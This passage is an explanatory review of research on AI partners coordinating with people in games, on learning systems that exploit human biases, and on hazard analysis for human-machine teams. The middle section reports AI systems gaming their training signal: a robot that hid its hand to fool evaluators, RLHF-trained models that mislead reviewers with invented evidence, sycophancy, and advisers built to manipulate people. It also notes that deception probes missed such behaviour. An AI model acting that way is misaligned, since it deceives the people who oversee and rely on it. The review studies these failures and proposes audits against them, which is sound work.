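The slope of this curve is 4*p* − 2. If *p* starts at 0.51, the slope is positive and training pushes *p* up to 1. If it starts at 0.49, training pushes it down to 0. The random starting value therefore determines which button the agent learns to press. Either way, it ends with a perfect score of 1. But if an agent that always presses A meets one that always presses B, they score 0 every time, whereas two people tossing coins would average 0.5. More self-play can't fix this because both agents already have the highest possible training score.

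If the game also has a button C that pays 0.9 when both players press it, the best self-play score still comes from A or B. But a stranger has no reason to prefer A to B, and C is the only button that stands out, so two strangers who reason this way both press C and score 0.9. Zero-shot coordination aims for this kind of success with a partner never met in training. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues built the same reasoning into a 2020 method called Other-Play, which in effect swaps the labels of interchangeable options during training. An agent that always presses A then matches its partner only half the time, so C becomes the better choice. The designer has to know which options are interchangeable, which is hard in a complicated task.

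Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explained that the same problem doesn't spoil self-play at Go because an opponent's unexpected moves don't hurt the program. In a competitive game, a program can choose a move that guarantees 3 points, and it may score 7 if its opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, it may choose a move worth 8 points if its partner gives the best reply, but score only 1 if the partner does something else. The paper also describes agents that learned the card game Hanabi together and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

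### The cooking game

Carroll and colleagues tested their argument in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which has since become the standard test. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points. Each of the five kitchens poses a different problem. In one the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another neither can finish a soup alone.

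The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They trained two models to imitate people's moves, each on half of the recordings. They then trained a "human-aware" agent in games with the first model and used the second to stand in for people in tests. The agents it was compared with had trained with copies of themselves or with a group of agents that learned together.

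When paired with the stand-in, the self-trained agents scored far lower than they had with copies of themselves, and they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The human-aware agent did much better. With real people, it beat the self-trained agents in most kitchens, but by a smaller margin than with the stand-in, and the difference was significant in only some kitchens.

In one example, a person stands near a finished soup, and the agent stands near a pot that needs another onion. The quickest plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to serve the soup. If the person goes for a plate instead, an agent that assumes an ideal partner keeps heading for a plate too. They duplicate work, as the drone and the operator do when both search sector A, and nobody fills the pot.

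Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) later measured this effect in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, training ten agents by self-play in each kitchen. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where each soup earned 20 points, the agents averaged 287 points (about 14 soups) with copies of themselves and 41 points (about two soups) with each other.

### Imitating people

Training with a model of people is the most direct remedy, but the model may be inaccurate. Carroll and colleagues' imitations of people sometimes walked into each other until a rule made them move at random. A planning program that relied on such a model could do much worse than one with an accurate model, because the two cooks got stuck.

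*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the imitations with the original recordings by the share of onions and deliveries each player handled, and found that the imitations covered only part of the human range. Its remedy was to train the agent with partners that have hidden preferences. One partner might gain 5 points whenever it picks up an onion, while another loses 5, so the agent has to learn to work with both.

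This gap also weakens tests that use imitations in place of people. Many later studies use the recordings from 2019. One from November 2026 trained the imitation for each kitchen on at most five recorded games, and for one kitchen on three. A high score with these imitations shows that an agent can work with a rough copy of a few people.

### Varied partners

A second approach needs no human data. In Fictitious Co-Play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers train several agents by self-play from different random starting points and save copies of each early, midway and late in training, so the collection includes beginners as well as experts. They then freeze these copies and train a new agent to work with all of them. In the button game, the new agent would meet some partners that press A and others that press B, so it could not rely on either habit.

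The collection of training partners may still miss the way people play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trained a generative model on recorded play, then drew new partners from it. A small amount of human data can make those partners behave more like people. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combined generated partners with adversarial training, which looks for partners the agent handles badly. Both studies tested their agents with real people, and the second had 40 participants.

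Kang and colleagues created variety by making parts of the game unattractive. They take a situation *s*′ that has come up in training, such as a cook standing in a particular corridor, and penalise a practice partner for getting close to it:

new reward = old reward − α / (distance from *s*′ + ε)

Here α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner still has to make soup, so it learns another route. The main agent then trains in the ordinary game, half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners, and is not told what those partners are avoiding.

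Some situations are too important to block, since a partner that avoids the only plates will never serve anything. The software therefore estimates how much each block lowers the expected score, Δ*V*, and chooses blocks with a probability proportional to *e*^(−βΔ*V*), where β rises from 0 to 1 during training. If blocking a corridor lowers the expected score by 0.5 and blocking the plates lowers it by 4, the software is equally likely to choose either at first, but by the end it is 33 times as likely to choose the corridor.

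These are the average scores when agents from separate training runs of the same method played together:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 160 |

In Counter Circuit, the score fell from 168 to 38 without the detouring partners, and to 69 without the copies. The comparison somewhat favours state blocking, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment but followed the original implementations for the other methods.

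They also had 40 people play 60-second games without knowing which method controlled their partner. State blocking had the highest scores in all five kitchens, the best ratings for smooth cooperation and the fewest collisions per delivery. The last measure depends partly on the score, since a pair that collides six times has a rate of 2 if it delivers three soups but 1 if it delivers six. Collisions per minute would show more directly whether the agent kept out of people's way.

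### Varied kitchens

An agent that always trains in one kitchen can memorise a routine for it. In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues trained a single self-play agent in a huge number of generated kitchens, where no fixed routine would work. This training improved its play with unfamiliar partners as well as in unfamiliar kitchens. But results varied by kitchen in Kang and colleagues' comparison, where agents trained this way scored an average of 175 together in Coordination Ring, slightly more than Fictitious Co-Play, and only 52 in Counter Circuit.

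Private conventions can survive this training. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, examined a group of such agents at one corner of a ring-shaped kitchen. Some preferred to go clockwise and others counterclockwise. Either direction works if both cooks choose it, but cooks going opposite ways meet head on.

Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained six agents separately across generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then learned to work with these saved versions, again across many kitchens. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which it could do well only by predicting its partner's move.

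In a simple task where two agents had to meet at the same goal, the agent trained only on varied environments scored about half as much as the new one when both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar. In Overcooked, 73 people each played one short game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. The new agent scored highest in both kitchens, although it had trained in neither and four of the other five agents had. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

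The agent seems to estimate its partner's skill. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to finish filling another. With a beginner, it carried the onion to the pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Its estimates for people loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported.

Nobody has yet compared this agent with state blocking, and each method performed best in its own developers' trial. Kang and colleagues' agents train in the kitchen where they will work, so Zhang and colleagues' method looks safer if the kitchen might change.

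### Adapting during play

Another approach is to identify the partner's strategy during the game, much as an assistive arm infers its user's goal. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, sorted recorded play into types of strategy and trained an agent to respond to each. As a game proceeds, the software gives more weight to the types that best predict the partner's actions.

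People change strategy, and ordinary updating copes badly with that. Suppose there are two types, and each action is three times as likely under the right one. After 30 actions of one type, the odds in its favour are 3³⁰ to 1. If the partner then switches, it takes 31 more actions before the software favours the new type. Li and colleagues avoid this by sharing out a little of the weight after each action:

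new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α / *K*

where *K* is the number of types. With α at 0.1, the weight of the unlikely type never falls below 5%, and the software favours the new type after three actions. In simulated games where the partner changed halfway through, the version without sharing scored markedly less in the second half.

Li and colleagues recruited 119 people, though their reported statistics imply that about 85 counted toward the team scores. The adaptive agent scored significantly higher than both comparison agents. In simulations, however, it scored only 28 points in Forced Coordination, compared with 70 for an agent that did not identify its partner's strategy. The researchers suggest that fixed roles mattered more than flexibility there.

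In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue that an agent should also steer the team toward ways of working that score well. Their software estimates how closely the current game resembles each of its practice teams, then averages those teams' quality scores, weighted by resemblance. If play looks 70% like a team with a quality of 0.4 and 30% like one with 0.9, the estimated quality is 0.55. During training, the agent earns a bonus for raising this estimate.

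They tested this with ten single players and ten pairs, each teamed with one machine. The agent significantly beat both rivals in one of three kitchens with single players and in a different one with pairs, where it scored 479 against 435 and 423. People still trusted it less than they trusted human teammates. A partner that steers also needs to be right about which routine is better, and in one three-cook kitchen the learned agents did worse than a simple hand-designed strategy.

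Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, train an agent to use reusable skills that stay consistent across similar partners. They report better results than earlier methods, but their tests used simulated partners and models that imitate people.

### Partners written as code

In late November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues showed in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that general-purpose language models can solve much of this problem without a special training method. They gave coding agents the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that would cooperate with independently written partners. The agents could test a program only with copies of itself or with partners they wrote themselves. The finished program then played without help from the language model.

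The experiments used a harder version of Overcooked, in which scores can be negative. Across its six kitchens, ordinary self-play agents averaged between 145 and 195 when paired with copies of themselves, but between −81 and 40 with agents from other training runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged between 134 and 231 with copies of themselves and between 130 and 218 with programs the same model wrote in separate sessions. Programs by different models also worked well together.

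Self-play feedback evidently doesn't have to produce private conventions if the agent knows it will meet strangers. More capable models were better at whichever goal they had. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest score with copies of the agent rather than with strangers, the more capable models wrote programs that depended more heavily on private conventions.

The programs might agree because the models learned the same background knowledge from much the same text. Memory of the test is unlikely to explain the results, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and its programs still beat the older methods. People also use shared background knowledge when they work with strangers, but theirs may differ from a language model's.

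Hanabi offers a partial check, because many players follow published conventions. The researchers used a bot that follows one set of these conventions and scores 21.1 when paired with a copy of itself. Older methods scored between 4.0 and 5.6 with this bot. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with it, and 20.3 when the model had read the conventions. But conventions help only if the partner uses them, and reading them made no clear difference with two other bots that had learned from records of human games.

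Chirra and colleagues tested no human players, and they warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

### How much evidence comes from people

The studies differ in how long anyone played with the agents:

| Study | Real people | Play with each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Yes | 400 time steps |
| Li and colleagues | 119 recruited | 4 minutes |
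| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 60-second games |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 200 time steps |
| Sheng and Paleja | 30 | Three games of up to 400 time steps |
| Ahmad and colleagues | None | – |
| Chirra and colleagues | None | – |

These games can show whether an agent gets in the way of a person it has not played with before, but they are too short to show whether people and agents develop good habits together.

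### From kitchens to control rooms

The explanation for private conventions should apply well beyond cooking, because it requires only that there be several good ways to cooperate. Two self-trained vehicles could agree about who goes first at a narrow bridge and still confuse a human driver. The language models that followed American and Indian driving rules failed for the same reason.

The rankings of methods are much less likely to carry over. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained in a single kitchen failed when tested on 100 new ones. If a method fails when the counters are moved, its success in one kitchen is weak evidence that it would work in a control room.

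The game also leaves out much of what makes such work difficult. In the original version, both cooks can see everything and know the goal, whereas an operator in a control room may have to act on something that only a colleague has seen. Sheng and Paleja did not allow their players to talk, and their game waited for everyone to act before it moved on, but a vehicle can't wait for its driver. Li and colleagues slowed their agents to human speed.

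Average scores also hide rare failures. Suppose one agent helps to deliver 10 soups in every game, while another helps to deliver 12 in 19 games out of 20 but blocks the only corridor in the other game, so that none are delivered. The second agent has the higher average, at 11.4 soups. That makes it the better partner in a cooking game, but few operators would accept a partner that completely obstructed them on one shift in 20.

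The Arizona experiments come closer to real operations. Crew members had separate jobs, exchanged typed messages and faced deliberate failures during 40-minute missions. But the pilot was either hand-built software or a person imitating it, and most of the crew members were students new to the task.

None of these studies used a learned partner in a real control room or vehicle. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky that combined self-play with human driving data to make simulated drivers more compatible with people. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, which covers ships that crews operate from shore, reports that human-autonomy teams struggle to reorganise when something new happens, but its evidence for this comes largely from research on remotely piloted aircraft.

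## Systems that learn to exploit human biases, from 2019

A machine that predicts people well can harm them by exploiting their biases if it scores higher when they judge wrongly. This harm, called bias exploitation, differs from that of a cooking partner that gets in people's way because it predicts them badly.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a robot that human evaluators were training to grasp objects by judging whether its behaviour looked right. The robot instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which made it appear to have a grip. Training strengthened whatever behaviour the evaluators rewarded, so the robot could fool them without any concept of an evaluator. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

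### When acceptance is the score

Suppose an alert system is right 70% of the time, and its software earns a point whenever the operator accepts an alert. It can use a plain display or a confident one with firm wording and bold colours:

| | Plain display | Confident display |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts the operator accepts | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong alerts the operator accepts | 30% | 80% |
| All alerts the operator accepts | 72% | 90.5% |
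| Accepted errors, as a share of all alerts | 9% | 24% |
| Alerts the operator judges correctly | 84% | 72.5% |

The acceptance rate is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.72 with the plain display and (0.7 × 0.95) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.905 with the confident one. Software that tries both and keeps the higher-scoring one will choose the confident display, even though its alerts are no more accurate. Accepted errors account for 15 of the 18.5 percentage points of extra acceptance.

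The confident display does halve the share of alerts that are right but rejected, from 7% to 3.5%. It would be the better choice if rejecting a right alert did more than 4.3 times as much harm as accepting a wrong one (15/3.5), as it might with a fire alarm. But scoring displays by acceptance favors the confident one regardless of how the two harms compare.

### Adversaries trained on human choices

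Machines can exploit people's errors more when the errors are predictable. In *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019) predicted errors using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks. In their worked example, people treat a 1% chance as almost 6% and a 90% chance as 70%, so an option worth 2.3 on average can seem better than one worth 2.5. The researchers used such errors to plan police patrols that would lead opportunistic criminals to expect more than they got. The criminals were simulated to follow the theory, so the study could not show whether the plan would fool real ones.

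Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to predict people's choices from records of ordinary play. They then trained an adversary against this network, because it could simulate human players in far more games than real people would be willing to play. Finally, they tested the adversary online against new volunteers in three tasks.

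In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square but could decide when. To steer people toward a target square, it tended to reward that square when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was likely to miss them. People chose the target 70% of the time.

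In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape but not a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 shapes, and it received no information about how well participants were doing. It moved more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

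The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person could hand over up to 20 units, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, began with generous repayments and then cut them sharply. It earned significantly more from its 209 partners than random repayments did. Another, trained to even out the two sides' earnings, played with 155 partners and left a significantly smaller gap than random repayments did.

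Participants had little money at stake, and the adversary controlled more of their surroundings than an alert system would. The task with the squares also had no comparison group, and its 50% baseline is the rate that equal choice would produce. Still, the adversary's success depended on data about people. The adversary trained on human choices got simulated human players to make the target choice 76% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained on a standard learning algorithm.

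### Training on approval

Dezfouli and colleagues set out to steer people, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary training could produce models that mislead people even when no one intended it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training pushes the first model toward answers with high predicted ratings.

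The researchers trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. In a pilot study, evaluators had judged programs mostly by a few simple tests. The researchers therefore used a simple imitation of the evaluators instead of predicted ratings, rewarding the second model when its program passed the two easiest tests.

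| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs evaluators accepted, before → after | All evaluation errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the model's training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row of the table, the evaluators became less accurate than a coin toss. They were still careful, using the full three minutes per question and writing slightly more tests for the programs. But the trained model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

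Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was correct. When those models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the reward, not from training in general.

The models were tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the same conflict between ratings and truth has appeared elsewhere. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, but also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. The conflict also affected a product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was so flattering that it was unreliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

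Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, the probability of each answer changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the raters' habits give agreement 0.5 more reward than correction. With β at 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*, which raises the rate to 54%, and with β at 4 the rate reaches 76%. If correction had the 0.5 advantage instead, a β of 2 would reduce agreement to 14%. Training therefore amplifies whichever preference the ratings contain. The rate rises by less if the model rarely agrees with false beliefs to begin with, since a β of 2 would raise a rate of 1% only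 to 2.7%.

To see how often ratings favour agreement, the researchers used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

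Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. They have not tested this, but it matters for operators, who would usually rate advice on their own decisions.

### Advisers built to mislead

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people. Participants considered imaginary purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. A neutral agent tried to help, a manipulative agent had a hidden aim, and a third agent had a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics.

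In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral agent, 42.3% with the manipulative agent and 41.5% with the manipulative agent that also had tactics. For purchases, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two different figures for the neutral agent, 28.3% and 35.8%, both well below that. A hidden aim was enough to make people switch more often, and adding tactics made little difference.

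At least three-quarters of the people in every manipulated group still called their agent helpful. But the participants had nothing at stake, and people may think harder about their own money than about an imaginary purchase.

People in teams are also vulnerable. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI adviser. For each question, the students divided points among themselves and the adviser, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The adviser was 75% accurate for the first ten questions. After that, it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, using a model of how the team's trust would change.

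Scores fell significantly when the adviser used a model learned from data (*p* < 0.01), but the fall was not significant when it used a model based on psychological theory (*p* = 0.12). The teams learned to distrust the adviser only after it had done significant harm.

The researchers measured the fall in scores against the first ten questions, so tiredness could explain part of it. Tiredness is less likely to explain why the learned model did significantly more damage than the theoretical one. Musaffar and colleagues think the attack would be largely ineffective outside such games, because it needs prompt and accurate information about who was right.

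Evidence from professional operators at work is still missing. In the closest experiment from 2026, *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 online workers from software and IT services defended a simulated network against an attacker that learned as it played. They were more likely to protect the same part of the network again after a successful defence than after a failure. An attacker might learn to exploit that habit, but the experiment did not test whether this one did.

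### Telling the causes apart

A log that shows an operator accepting a wrong alert does not show why. The cause may be ordinary automation bias, a display that the software learned to use, or a deliberate plan. Each calls for different evidence:

| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary automation bias | Operators accept wrong advice just as often when the display is fixed and the software gains nothing from acceptance |
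| Exploitation learned by accident | Accepted errors increase as the software learns from acceptance, and decrease when it learns from outcomes instead |
| Designed manipulation | Instructions, objectives or test records show that someone wanted the harmful result, or knew about it and kept it |

These causes can combine. In the alert example, operators accept 30% of wrong alerts even with the plain display, perhaps because of automation bias or because the alerts are hard to check. The confident display raises this to 80%, but finding out why the software uses that display requires its training history. An accidental effect can also become deliberate exploitation if the manufacturer discovers it and keeps the display because customers like high acceptance rates.

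Showing the plain display on randomly chosen shifts would measure the effect of the confident one. About 20 wrong alerts on each display would be enough to tell a rate of 30% from one of 80%. If 30% of alerts are wrong, collecting that many takes about 67 alerts per display. If only 1% are wrong, it takes about 2,000, and someone has to identify the wrong ones.

Simple warning signs are less informative. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several definitions of excessive reliance, such as accepting advice more often than it is right, or accepting wrong advice more often than right advice. By the first definition, operators rely too much on both the confident display (90.5% acceptance against 70% accuracy) and the plain one (72% acceptance). By the second, they rely too much on neither, because they still accept right alerts more often than wrong ones. A rise in the acceptance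 of wrong alerts from one software version to the next would be a better sign.

Questioning the machine may not help either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a language model changes its answer under challenge, an observer cannot tell whether it has corrected an error or given in. Investigators could test for this by challenging right answers as well as wrong ones. If the model abandons both equally often, a changed answer is not evidence that the operator was right.

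Detectors that read a model's internal activity have also proved unreliable. Wen and colleagues tested one such detector, called a probe. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe to detect, with nearly perfect accuracy, faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. The probe did little better than chance on the model that had learned by accident to mislead evaluators. A probe that detects deception in a model trained to deceive may therefore miss deception that a model learns by accident.

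### Outcomes and audits

The most direct remedy is to score the machine on what happens after the operator acts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that advised simulated shoppers. When training used ratings from the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose but the real benefit to shoppers fell below zero. One chatbot falsely claimed that products had 8K screens. When the ratings came after a simulated purchase revealed what the shopper got, both satisfaction and real benefit rose. A language model gave the ratings in these simulations, but the researchers also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction in a study with real people.

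The simulated outcomes can be somewhat inaccurate, but they must not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. Otherwise, the chatbot could still gain by raising false hopes.

An outcome score can also fail if it only rewards success. Suppose the alert software earns a point for each accepted alert that turns out to be right, and loses nothing for accepted errors. The plain display then earns 0.63 points per alert and the confident one 0.665, so the software still chooses the confident display. If each accepted error costs *c* points, the scores become:

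plain = 0.63 − 0.09*c*

confident = 0.665 − 0.24*c*

The plain display does better once *c* is above about 0.23. The earlier suggestion to award the search drone points only for detections that a ground crew confirms needs the same correction if a bolder display would also get a few more real traces accepted.

Outcomes may become known months later or not at all. If an operator rejects an alert, often nobody checks whether the alert was correct, so the software learns nothing from correct alerts that the operator rejected. Checking a random sample of rejected alerts would help, though it takes time.

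Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with a false belief that is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 30%, so the bias would remain but not grow. The method also needs software that can detect agreement reliably, and a model in training might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers proved that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not measured how well it works in practice.

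Auditors can look for exploitation directly by measuring how often operators accept wrong advice from each version of the software. To identify the wrong advice, auditors need more time or better information than the operators had. Reviewers with the same three minutes as the evaluators in the RLHF study would probably have approved the same wrong answers.

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues suggest an audit for systems that control when people receive rewards. Auditors would fit a small neural network to each user's record of choices and flag people whose response to an unrewarded choice had moved outside the natural range. The researchers found such shifts in data from two tasks like those Dezfouli and colleagues used. But to establish the natural range, auditors need records of people whom nobody was steering, which a company that has always tuned its rewards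 may not have.

### Models that can correct or exploit

A machine could also reduce people's errors by predicting them. In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) argue that AI systems should model human biases to work better with people, and note that casinos and advertisers have long used the same biases to manipulate people. One bias they discuss is the decoy effect, in which a poor option makes another option look better. They ask whether AI could learn to place decoys effectively and whether it could learn to spot them.

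The alert system shows how little separates the two uses. Suppose the software can estimate the probability *q* that a particular alert is right. Compared with the plain display, the confident one adds 0.05*q* accepted right alerts and 0.5(1 − *q*) accepted errors. If a missed alert and an accepted error do equal harm, the confident display is worth using only when

0.05*q* > 0.5(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above about 91%. Software that follows this rule uses its knowledge of the operator's errors to prevent them. If its score counts acceptances instead, the same knowledge leads it to use the confident display every time. The acceptance rates would also need regular updating, because operators would learn that the confident display usually means a reliable alert.

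Other models of people can also be used either to help them or to exploit them. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an adviser could use predictions of trust to help a team notice when it trusts the wrong member. George and colleagues found that people's behaviour before any manipulation predicted their susceptibility to it (correlation −0.60). An employer could use such a prediction to give some operators extra protection, and a manipulator could use it to choose targets.

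Having a good purpose does not settle who should decide how a system influences people. The adversary that evened out earnings in the investment game did so by steering people toward an outcome the experimenters had chosen. An operator may welcome a display that compensates for tiredness but object to one that quietly discourages them from overruling the machine, even if overruling it is usually a mistake.

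Refusing to model operators would avoid this problem, but it would also rule out displays that adapt to their errors. Inspecting an operator model on its own cannot show whether it helps or harms operators, because that depends on how the software is scored. Changing the scoring can turn a system that corrects errors into one that exploits them, without any new data about the operators.

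## Hazard analysis and rules for human-machine teams, from 2021

The software's score and the operators' habits together determine whether a display exploits its operators, so an engineer who inspects only one of them will miss the problem. Many cases of conflict and discoordination are just as hard to find by inspecting the software or the operators alone. Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone uses it. Since about 2021, several research groups have been adapting it to teams of people and machines, while lawmakers and regulators have been writing rules for these teams.

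### Failures between parts that work

Multiplying the failure rates of a machine and its human supervisor underestimates their joint failure rate if they tend to miss the same things. Suppose a driverless car misses 1% of obstacles, and a remote operator watching its video misses 5%. If the two failed independently, both would miss 0.05% of obstacles. But the operator sees the road through the car's own cameras, so glare that hides an obstacle from the software may also hide it from the operator. If the operator misses 60% of the obstacles that the car misses, the joint rate is 0.6%, which is 12 times the estimate, even though both separate rates were accurate.

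Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, study remote operators and automated vehicles as one team. They start from human reliability analysis, which the energy industry uses to identify factors that make operators' errors more likely, and look for a counterpart in the vehicle to each factor. An operator's fatigue corresponds to degraded sensors or a shortage of memory, and an operator's tolerance for risk corresponds to the safety margins in the software. Other factors come from the situation, such as network delay, or from the organisation, such as the number of vehicles per operator. A separate group covers teamwork, including communication, leadership and awareness of roles. Analysts can use this list to decide what to examine, but it doesn't yet include how much each factor matters.

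Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further and argues that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her approach to AI. The approach treats people and machines as controllers in a single control structure, where each issues commands and receives feedback. A controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a model of what it controls. A human controller also needs an accurate model of how the machine behaves, which the pilots at Nagoya lacked.

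Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), examines each command in turn. Analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give the command, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. With two controllers, the answer for one can depend on what the other does. Suppose a rescue helicopter approaches the search drone at the same height. The operator can order the drone to descend, and its software can make it climb:

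| | Software does nothing | Software climbs |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator does nothing** | Drone stays in the helicopter's path | Safe |
| **Operator orders descent** | Safe | Commands cancel and the drone stays in the path |

An analyst who examined each command on the assumption that the other controller would do nothing would approve both.

Leveson's group extended STPA to find such combinations. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA review by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes the result, STPA-Teaming. Analysts use it to look for gaps, where nobody acts; overlaps, where two controllers act at once; botched transfers of control; and mismatches in authority. The number of combinations grows quickly. If two controllers can each give or withhold ten commands, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. An algorithm therefore starts with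 broad groups of commands and then refines the dangerous ones.

The MIT researchers also examined 101 aerospace systems for features such as shared authority and members who join or leave during a task. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of these features. The sample came mostly from the teaming literature and may not represent the industry, but it suggests that designers are adding kinds of interaction that older analyses didn't have to cover.

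### Drawing the paired loops

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method that a design team could use before building anything. The method starts from a military description of decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The analyst draws one loop for the person and another for the machine, then marks every point where information passes between them. For each exchange, the analyst lists general ways it could go wrong, adapts them to the specific task, and traces their causes and effects through the diagram.

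Six of the questions concern the machine's output. For software that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers, they might turn up these failures:

| Property | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | An aircraft short of fuel gets too late a slot |
| Bias | Do unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | The software always allows too little time for large aircraft |
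| Variability | Does the same input give the same output? | Two identical requests produce different orders |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output a lot? | A slight shift in the wind reorders the queue |
| Uncertainty | Does the system handle and report confidence properly? | A guess looks the same on screen as a near certainty |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually in unfamiliar conditions? | Two emergencies at once produce a useless order |

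The analyst also asks whether people will use the output as the designer intended, rely on it in unintended ways (misuse), ignore it (disuse) or abuse it.

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an imaginary airport where an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. They got the idea from a real incident in December 2023, in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy, complex workload missed a chance to land it sooner. In the example, the software and the controller each work out where to fit the extra aircraft into the queue. The controller then sees the software's recommendation and chooses between the two plans.

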